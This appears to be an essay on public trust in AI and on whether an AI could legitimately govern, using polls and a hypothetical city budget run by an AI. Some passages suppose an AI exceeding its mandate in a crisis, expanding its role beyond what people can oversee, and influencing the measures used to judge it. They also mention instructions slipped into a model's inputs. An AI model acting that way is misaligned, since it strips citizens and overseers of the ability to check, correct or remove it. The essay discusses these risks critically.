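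*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026), the Project's paper on its own sampling, compares each group's share of a sample with its share of the world's population. The score is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences, so a perfect match scores 1. If half of a population were under 35 but 67% of the sample were, the share of younger people would be 17 points too high and the share of older people 17 points too low, giving a score of 0.83.

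The first seven rounds had average representativeness scores of 0.99 on gender and 0.60 on country. When Hadfield sorted people by country, gender and age together, the average was 0.34, compared with a possible 0.79 for an ideal sample of 1,000. Researchers can correct for this by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, but the results then depend heavily on a few respondents. Hadfield estimates that about 1,000 participants give as much precision as 189 people chosen at random, so the margin of error on a figure like 37% is about seven percentage points either way. The Project reported that agreement rose slightly from round to round in 2025, but changes that small could easily be noise.

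Weighting cannot correct for countries where nobody took part, or for differences between 60-year-olds who answer surveys on Prolific and other 60-year-olds. However, the dialogues reach more countries than most other surveys. The World Values Survey, a much larger study that recruits by random sampling, scores only 0.20 on the same combined measure because it covers fewer countries, although its results are far more precise.

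The bias probably exaggerates trust in AI overall, but part of it may have the opposite effect. The Melbourne Business School's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) covers more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, with representative samples. The school's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies trust and accept AI more than people in advanced ones. Most of the world's population lives in emerging economies, so if the dialogues include too few people from them, that would make trust in AI look lower than it is.

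### What national polls find

Polls that try to reflect whole populations find less favourable views of AI. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), only 11% of Americans thought society should adopt AI widely, and 21% thought it should avoid AI altogether. Almost half of those aged 65 and over (48%) did not trust AI at all, about twice the rate among millennials. Of the people and organisations the poll asked about, including AI companies, only respondents themselves, their families and their friends were trusted more than distrusted. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports the same wariness on both sides of the Atlantic, towards both AI and the executives who promote it.

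*Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports that the polling company Opinium surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain for the innovation charity Nesta. About 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, and 41% thought that AI was dangerous and that public services should not use it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, asked a narrower question about what AI could do for government. Its *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that more than four in ten people thought AI could help governments improve services or reduce costs. Fewer were confident that governments would provide safeguards such as fairness, privacy and effective human oversight.

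Respondents' ages, how they were recruited, and the wording of the questions account for some of the difference between these polls and the Global Dialogues. People asked to rate "AI" in general may think of surveillance or lost jobs, while those asked to rate chatbots probably think of one that recently helped them with a task such as writing a letter. Answers about AI in general are probably a better guide to how people would react to an AI-run tax office.

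The OECD's survey also casts doubt on the dialogues' low ranking of human government. It found that 40% of people trust their national government and 43% do not. People trust the civil service, local government, police and courts more, whereas in the dialogues civil servants were among the least trusted. Trust in national government was 47 percentage points higher among people who feel they have a say than among those who do not, a far larger gap than those between demographic groups. These figures do not show whether people who feel ignored would welcome an AI system that at least answers them, or distrust an AI-run government even more because it gives them no vote.

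### Advice, decisions and losing

The survey questions don't distinguish between three attitudes, and a person can have one without the others. She might trust an AI's advice, prefer that it make the decision, or accept its decision even when it denies her something she wanted.

More than half of participants in the Global Dialogues trust a chatbot to look after their interests, but that trust commits them to little, since they can ignore its advice. Even this trust may not extend to politics. In *Don't ask AI for election advice*, de León, Votta and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,000 Dutch people how likely they were to consult an AI tool about candidates, parties or election issues. Of the respondents, 77% said it was unlikely and 13% were undecided, so at most about one in ten said it was likely. These were statements of intent, and some people may use chatbots for such questions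 without thinking of it as election advice.

How many people prefer AI to decide depends on the alternative. A quarter of Europeans would let it make important decisions, over a third of the Project's participants think it would do better than politicians, and under 4% choose it when they could decide for themselves. Many who say that AI would decide better may mainly be expressing a low opinion of politicians, in which case their view could change if politicians improved, even if AI stayed the same.

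Willingness to accept a loss matters most for allegiance, but these surveys provide the least evidence about it. The closest they come is a question from the Collective Intelligence Project's 2025 rounds, in which 28% of respondents thought an AI should overrule existing rules or authorities when its calculations point to a better result. Those respondents sided with an AI against an existing institution, at least in the abstract. But the figure comes from the Project's review of 2025, which also misplaced the 58%, and respondents may have imagined results that were better for them.

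In the sixth round, however, the Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that around eight in ten people wanted AI to ask permission before acting in high-stakes matters such as money or medicine, even if that made it slower. Among those who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes a mistake. The trust people place in AI is therefore trust in something they can refuse. A government cannot let everyone refuse its decisions, because it would collect very little tax if it needed each taxpayer's permission. To learn about allegiance, pollsters would have to describe an AI decision that leaves the respondent worse off and ask whether it should stand even if the elected council opposes it.

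### Who gains if people trust the tool but not its maker

If people defer to a chatbot, which cannot itself hold office or spend a budget, power goes to whoever can change how it behaves, currently usually the company that trains it. The Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* describes the public as trusting "the product, not the producer" and warns that companies can shape people's behaviour and decisions even when those people distrust the companies' intentions. Users do not see how decisions are made about what the system should recommend.

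A company could gain standing from a trusted chatbot, much as the European Union gained it from national governments, and could lose it in the same way once people saw who was setting the terms. If a company were caught using its chatbot to favour a political party, people's trust in the chatbot might fall to the level of their trust in the company. But users might also forgive a tool they rely on every day, and no survey has yet followed people through such a scandal.

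Governments could gain instead if they ran the AI themselves, as Albania's does. But people's trust in their own chatbots might not extend to a government's AI, since only two in five British adults trust the public sector to use AI responsibly. In the sixth round, respondents in Asia had more trust in AI companies and less confidence in government, while Europeans leaned towards public institutions and regulation. Europeans who came to prefer AI decisions might therefore still want a public body in charge of them, whereas some people in Asia might be content with a company.

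For now, competition limits what any company gains. If a chatbot's advice starts to look slanted, users can quickly switch to a rival, which makes them more like customers than followers. They could not switch away from an AI system that assessed their taxes or ruled on their appeals.

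## Whether better results can give AI a right to rule

A taxpayer who cannot switch to another assessor may want to know what right the assessor has to her money. Her question is about normative legitimacy, so surveys cannot answer it.

Suppose the city of Midford tests an AI system on its budget. Residents first vote on five measures of success: how long people wait for home care, how late the buses are, how quickly the city mends its roads, how many people sleep on the street and how much the city owes. For four years the elected council sets the budget for the northern half of the city and the AI sets it for the southern half, with the same money per resident. The southern half does better on all five measures. The city then gives the AI control of the whole budget, and in the first year the AI closes the day centre where Marta's disabled son spends his weekdays, a service that none of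 the five measures covered.

Even if the AI pursues the five measures honestly and nobody has tampered with it, whether it has a right to set Midford's budget depends partly on what "right" means. The city might be justified in enforcing the AI's budget without Marta having any duty to obey it. Some philosophers call an authority legitimate if it is justified in enforcing its decisions, while others, including Joseph Raz, say that people must also have an obligation to obey.

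### Raz's view of authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. He argues that an authority's job is to help people do what they already have reason to do, a view he calls the service conception. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, illustrates it with Andy, a patient who knows nothing about medicine. Andy has reason to take whichever drug will cure him best, and he is more likely to take it if he follows his doctor's orders than if he chooses for himself. The doctor therefore has authority over Andy about drugs. She may have none over a patient who is a better doctor than she is, unless that patient is too upset by his own illness to think clearly.

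Raz calls the general rule the normal justification thesis. One party normally has authority over a person if she is likely to conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by accepting that party's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The directives should be based mainly on those reasons, and they replace some of them, much as a court's judgment replaces the two sides' arguments.

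Raz adds two conditions, which Placani (2021) sets out in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The independence condition limits authority to matters where getting things right is more important than deciding for oneself. The knowability condition requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate.

A city budget requires little of residents except that they pay tax. Marta already has reason to pay a fair share of the cost of roads and home care, but she can't work out alone what her share is, so she does better by paying the bill. On Raz's test, the AI has a good claim to authority over her as a taxpayer.

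The council also has a good claim to authority, which is a problem for the argument from performance. Raz's thesis compares following an authority with deciding for oneself, not with following a different authority, and Marta would do better by paying the council's bill than by setting her own. If two bodies both qualify, and the money is only useful when most people pay the same one, residents have reason to follow whichever body is collecting it. Hershovitz makes the related point that a body able to enforce a rule about which side of the road to drive on may be a legitimate authority without any expertise. So better results could give Midford a good reason to choose the AI, but the council wouldn't lose its authority just because it lost the trial.

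The objection most relevant to AI is that Raz's test seems to ignore how a ruler came to rule. *The Limits of Razian Authority* attributes to Hershovitz the objection that the test cannot deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator, and considers this stronger than the objection that Raz puts no limits on what an authority may command. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz's service conception cannot convincingly explain where democratic authority comes from.

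Raz's defenders can appeal to the independence condition. Placani imagines a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member who doesn't care about slides loses nothing by leaving the matter to the board, but a member for whom the choice was an important exercise of her autonomy might not be bound. Taxes and care homes matter far more than slides, but one voter among 200,000 does not decide the budget for herself under the council either. If the condition protects her, it must be because the residents decide together, but Raz states it for a single person. Other critics of Raz have asked for a special bond between rulers and ruled, and he considers whether consent or membership of a community could supply one. Midford's residents could consent to the AI, but it could hardly belong to their community as a councillor does.

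Placani doubts that people could know whether the conditions hold. Marta may have no way to decide whether shorter waits for home care are worth more than a say in the budget, because the two values have no common scale. A good record may also give her reason only to act as if the AI were legitimate, much as a defence lawyer works on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing it. The Midford trial produced strong evidence on five measures, but it couldn't show that those five cover everything Marta has reason to want.

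### Brennan's case for competent rule

The American philosopher Jason Brennan makes results more central than Raz does. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he treats political institutions as tools and thinks we should use whichever works best. He compares voters with jurors. A defendant can fairly complain about a jury that ignored the evidence, because the jury has power over him. Voters also have power over one another, and Brennan argues that many of them know very little about what they are voting on. He concludes that imposing high-stakes decisions on people is presumptively unjust if the body making them is incompetent or acts in bad faith. He is therefore open to epistocracy, in which political power depends partly on knowledge, if it would work better than democracy in practice.

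The best-known practical objection to epistocracy is that tests of political knowledge would favour people who are already well off, so the groups with the least power would lose what power they have. Midford's AI avoids this objection because it does not rank residents. It is also similar to one of Brennan's suggestions, which is to use survey data to estimate what the public would want if it were well informed, and then do that.

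But a defendant has a right only to a competent jury, not to the best one available. Midford's council did a worse job than the AI, but it may still have been competent. The jury argument would justify removing the council only if its budgets fell below some minimum standard, and then any competent body could replace it, such as a better council.

Brennan can reply that he doesn't need the jury argument here. If institutions are only tools, the AI should set the budget because it is the better tool. This argument is simpler, but it assumes that people's claim to a say rests only on the results of their having one. It also sets a high standard of proof, because it judges an institution by how it would work in real conditions, including the temptation to abuse it. The trial covered four years in which the AI had a rival and the whole city was watching. It didn't test what would happen once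 no other body knew how to write a budget.

### Estlund's objection that an expert is not a boss

The philosopher David Estlund has a short answer to anyone who claims power on the ground of knowing better: you may be right, but what makes you boss? Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), lays out the argument that Estlund wants to resist:

1. Some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and we should judge procedures by these outcomes.
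2. In any society, some people know more than others about which outcomes are better.
3. If so, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the power.
4. Power should therefore be concentrated in their hands.

Estlund can accept the claims about outcomes and knowledge and still reject the step from knowledge to power, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he argues that nobody has legitimate authority over others without a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view. Unreasonable or otherwise disqualified points of view don't count, so a fanatic has no veto. But reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, and Estlund thinks they may go on disagreeing even when one side is right.

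Midford's residents agreed on the measures, but that didn't settle that disagreement, because agreeing on a standard is different from agreeing to obey whoever meets it. A homeowner and a builder may agree on what makes a good roof, and the builder may have the best record in town, but he still can't start work on her house without her permission.

Estlund worries that a group of experts could have biases that come with their expertise and that nobody has yet identified. A more familiar suspicion is that experts will favour their own class or profession, and here the AI is better placed than a human expert because it belongs to neither. But it may have other biases. It could, for instance, favour services whose benefits are easy to count, and this bias would show up only in things that nobody measured. A day centre gives parents some rest and their children company, and the five measures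 include neither, so Marta has a reasonable ground for suspicion, and no result of the trial could remove it.

Estlund's critics say his requirement would rule out democracy too, because Marta could just as well refuse to accept majority rule. He replies that majority rule gives no citizen more power than another, so it doesn't depend on a claim about who knows better, which some citizens could reasonably reject. He thinks results matter, but he requires only that democracy do better than choosing at random, not that it be the best procedure available.

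This reply is less convincing when the gap in performance is large. Suppose the council's budgets leave Marta's neighbour waiting ten weeks for home care that the AI would provide in four. He could ask for a justification of the council's rule that *he* could accept, and "it does better than chance" is a weak one. Estlund's argument gives a strong reason against letting the AI take power based on its record, but a weaker reason against residents choosing to give it control of the budget, since its authority would then rest on their choice as well as its record.

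### Equal say as a sign of equal standing

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people are owed an equal say whether or not it improves decisions. In his account, everyone's interests matter equally, but people disagree about what treating one another as equals requires, and each person's judgment leans towards what she knows from her own life. A society must therefore treat people as equals in a way they can all see. Even people who disagree about what equality requires can see that each of them has one vote, so a government that ignores the result of a fair vote treats some people's judgment as worth less than others'.

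The AI may have given Marta's son the same weight as every other resident. She has no way to tell, and the letter announcing the closure would look the same if the AI had given him none.

Brennan replies that votes signify respect only by convention, and that people shouldn't put up with worse government for the sake of a symbol. People with equal votes also have very unequal influence, because homeowners who can spend an afternoon at a budget hearing get more attention than parents who can't. The AI could treat residents more equally and publish the weight it gives each of them.

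A published rule that gives everyone equal weight would help, but a king's subjects can also be equal to one another while none of them has a say. For Christiano, having a say is more than symbolic because it protects people whose lives others misunderstand. Marta knows things about day centres that nobody put on the list, and a councillor who needs her vote has a reason to listen. But Christiano accepts that a majority's authority weakens if the same minority loses every time, and parents of disabled children could be such a minority in Midford. They would then have a complaint against the council, though losing their vote would hardly remedy it.

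Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, consider what large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could do for democracy. They name six values that democratic procedures serve: equality, authorisation (control over those who act on the public's behalf), participation, conciliation between opposed interests, changes in people's views when they meet their opponents, and collective intelligence. An AI that wins on all of Midford's measures has shown only that it can match or beat the council on collective intelligence. In principle it could also be good at finding compromises.

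Lazar and Manuali are most worried about conciliation. They think a procedure for settling conflicts must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable, because it has to give the losers a reason to accept defeat. Marta can ask for a recount if she loses a referendum on the day centre by 60% to 40%. But if a language model weighs everyone's views and reports that residents prefer to close the centre, she can't inspect how it reached that conclusion. Running it again might give a different answer, and she can't rule out that someone slipped instructions into the material it read. In one project they discuss, a model drafted statements to represent participants' views, and 84% of participants said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali suspect that people would be more critical if the stakes were higher.

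They recommend keeping language models out of formal decisions and using them in public discussion, for example to translate, moderate online arguments and help people find information. Their criticism applies less well to a budget program that follows a published formula, which Marta's neighbours could run themselves. It also makes councils seem a little more transparent than they are. Anyone can count the votes that pass a council's budget, but the bargaining that produced it may be as hard to reconstruct as a model's reasoning.

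### Whether the AI could explain itself

Danaher argues that rule by algorithm, which he calls algocracy, threatens legitimacy even when it works well. In an algocracy, computer algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. Danaher holds that people must be able to participate in and understand a procedure for it to be legitimate, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding.

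He illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse, where software puts each item wherever there is space, so a novel may sit next to a frying pan. Workers know the purpose is to save room, but they could not find anything without the software. Danaher fears that a series of sensible improvements could gradually make government work the same way.

He thinks that legitimacy depends on both procedure and results. If only procedure mattered, a respectful process that reliably led to disaster would be legitimate. If only results mattered, officials could mistreat witnesses whenever it made verdicts more accurate. He also accepts that algorithms can catch more tax evasion than overworked officials, and might make decisions fairer by limiting officials' unconscious biases. Governments therefore have to weigh the opacity of algorithms against these benefits.

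The obvious objection is that citizens don't understand their government now. Few people in Midford ever read the council's budget, and those who wanted to challenge it had to rely on experts. Danaher admits this, but he thinks it is a compromise that we should improve on if we can. That is a reasonable hope, but the fair comparison for the AI is still the council's actual budget, which was hard to follow.

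The AI could also write Marta a letter. It might say that the day centre cost €900,000 a year and served 60 people, and that the same money would cut the wait for home care from six weeks to four for 500 people. She could follow every word of this, check the figures and argue with it. Danaher would ask for a little more, because he thinks people must be able to examine the factors that drive a system's decisions as well as its general purpose. He sees three obstacles:

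- Companies and governments keep many algorithms secret.
- Systems that learn their own rules from data often cannot show why they produced a particular result.
- Each program usually works on top of many others, so even its designers may not understand the whole.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes opaque reasoning, which people lack the tools or permission to see, from incomprehensible reasoning, which they could not follow even if they saw all of it. The sentencing software COMPAS was merely opaque. Its developer claimed its workings as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it only with warnings about its limits. Better tools and disclosure laws could make such a system less opaque. A two-hundred-page judgment is hard to read but not incomprehensible, because a determined citizen could work through it.

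Danaher considers giving citizens their own AI assistants to interpret the government's system, but he is doubtful, partly because of what happened in chess. In the years after computers overtook the best players, teams of people and computers did better than either alone, but the strongest players weren't always the best partners because they overruled the computer too often. Similarly, Marta's assistant might help her most if she simply believed it, but then she would be deferring to two systems instead of one.

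For a decision like the day centre, the explanation could meet much of Danaher's objection. Marta can judge the letter on its merits even if the AI's internal calculations differed from the reasoning in it, as long as the letter's figures are true and someone independent can check them. But the letter doesn't explain why cutting 500 people's wait by two weeks matters more than a day centre for 60. Adding a reason wouldn't tell her why the AI gets to decide, so Estlund and Christiano could still object.

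### Whether a vote could authorise the AI

Midford could hold a referendum every four years on whether to keep the AI. This would largely meet Christiano's objection, because each resident would have an equal say in who sets the budget. It would also help with Estlund's, because the AI's power would no longer rest on its expertise alone. If Marta asked why she should accept the AI's decisions, the city could tell her that the AI won a fair vote and that she can try to remove it at the next one.

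However, the AI's authority would then come from the vote, and its results would only be the residents' reason for voting for it. Anyone who thinks better results can give an AI a right to rule must also think it keeps that right after losing the vote. Suppose the residents dismiss it in anger over the day centre, although its record is still better than the council's. Brennan might say they had made a mistake that their neighbours should not have to suffer for. Christiano would say the AI must go. Most people would probably agree with Christiano, at least about a city budget.

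A referendum also doesn't entitle residents to give up voting permanently. On Christiano's view, a majority has no authority to take away people's equal standing, and residents not yet born at the time of the vote would have had no say. The vote has to be repeated, and the AI has to stop governing if it loses.

Rost doubts that this would stay true for long. He considers a more powerful system that operates within a constitutional mandate, which people can override and must periodically renew, and describes three ways in which its role could grow anyway:

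- Legislatures, impressed by its results, could hand it one new area after another, with a proper vote each time.
- In a crisis it could go beyond its mandate, and a grateful public might approve this afterwards.
- Policy areas overlap, so a system in charge of transport would have good reasons to ask for housing.

Even if each of Midford's votes were fair, the council could end up with nothing left to run. The referendum would then offer a choice between the AI and a body that hadn't written a budget for twenty years. Rost draws on the republican philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people are unfree if someone *could* interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind and never does. By this standard, a right to dismiss the AI protects residents only while they could manage without it. Midford would therefore need to reserve some decisions for people, much as Sahoo proposes,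 so that its staff still knew how to write a budget.

### Who chooses the measures

Midford's trial is as favourable to the AI as a trial could be. The AI did better on every agreed measure, so nobody needs to weigh the measures against each other to say that it did better on the list as a whole.

The weighing comes back as soon as the AI has more than one good budget to choose from. Suppose it finds these two, with invented figures for two of the five measures and no difference on the others:

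| Budget | Wait for home care | Average bus delay |
|---|---|---|
| Council's | 10 weeks | 12 minutes |
| AI's first option | 4 weeks | 11 minutes |
| AI's second option | 9 weeks | 5 minutes |

Both options beat the council on both measures. The first would suit people who need care, and the second would suit commuters. The AI would have won the trial with either, so neither the measures nor its record can settle which is better. Whoever chooses between them decides whose needs come first, which is what the council was elected to do. Better performance might show that the city should replace the council's budget, but not who should choose the new one.

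Residents could fix this by also voting on weights, say 60% for home care and 40% for buses, and on a rule for comparing weeks with minutes. They would also have to revise the list whenever they found something missing, such as day centres. The AI would then look like an ordinary public agency with an unusually precise mandate, and residents would hold the power to set that mandate.

A supporter of the AI could fairly say that councils are also judged by measures somebody chose, often vaguer ones. But residents can vote a council out without first agreeing on a list of measures. Marta can vote against it over the day centre, and her neighbour because he dislikes the mayor. An institution whose only claim to rule is its score on agreed measures can't justify its rule to people who reject those measures, unless it can show that the city adopted them through a fair procedure.

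### An authority far more capable than its subjects

People can still understand everything in Midford. Residents can read a bus timetable and auditors can check the debt. Rost asks what would happen if the AI were far more capable than any person or institution, so that nobody could follow its reasoning. He argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, which he calls cognitive comparability. He thinks this assumption has gone unexamined because it has always been true.

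On his account, several safeguards that normally work separately would then fail together. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but a legislature can still question its governor and replace her. Explaining, questioning and punishing all become weaker if overseers can't tell whether the institution is doing well.

Rost considers Raz's service conception the most promising route to legitimacy for AI, because people would not have to understand the AI's reasoning as long as they could judge its record. But he thinks a great difference in ability between AI and people would undermine this route too. The AI's decisions would change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without them, and it could foresee and influence the measures by which people judged it. Midford would face a mild form of the first difficulty as soon as the trial ended, because the northern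 half would no longer serve as a comparison.

The difficulty is worst for anyone who justifies the AI's authority by its results alone. People need measures that capture what they care about to judge those results. If only the AI is clever enough to tell whether the measures do that, people have to trust its judgment of the evidence that is supposed to show it can be trusted.

Rost raises the objection that he took his tests from democratic and republican theory, so any superhuman ruler was bound to fail them. He replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass on accountability, for example, while COMPAS partly fails on legitimacy. This partly answers the objection, but he also treats failing any one of his six tests as enough to rule a proposal out, while admitting that existing expert bodies don't fully pass all six. By that standard, the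 European Central Bank might be ruled out too.

People also may not need minds like their ruler's to judge it. Andy cannot follow his doctor's reasoning, but he can tell whether he is getting better. Some results of a very capable AI's rule would be just as easy to check, such as whether the city flooded. Others would be much harder to check, such as whether the city had become fairer, and there the regress that Rost describes is a serious problem. The argument is therefore strongest for decisions whose success is disputed or hard to observe, including many that people most want a say in.

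Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge the outcomes, and having several systems check one another. Midford could use a simpler version of this by permanently leaving one district under the council's budget. The city could still make the comparison, and the council would keep its experience. Residents of that district would wait longer for home care than everyone else, so the city would have to justify the arrangement to them.
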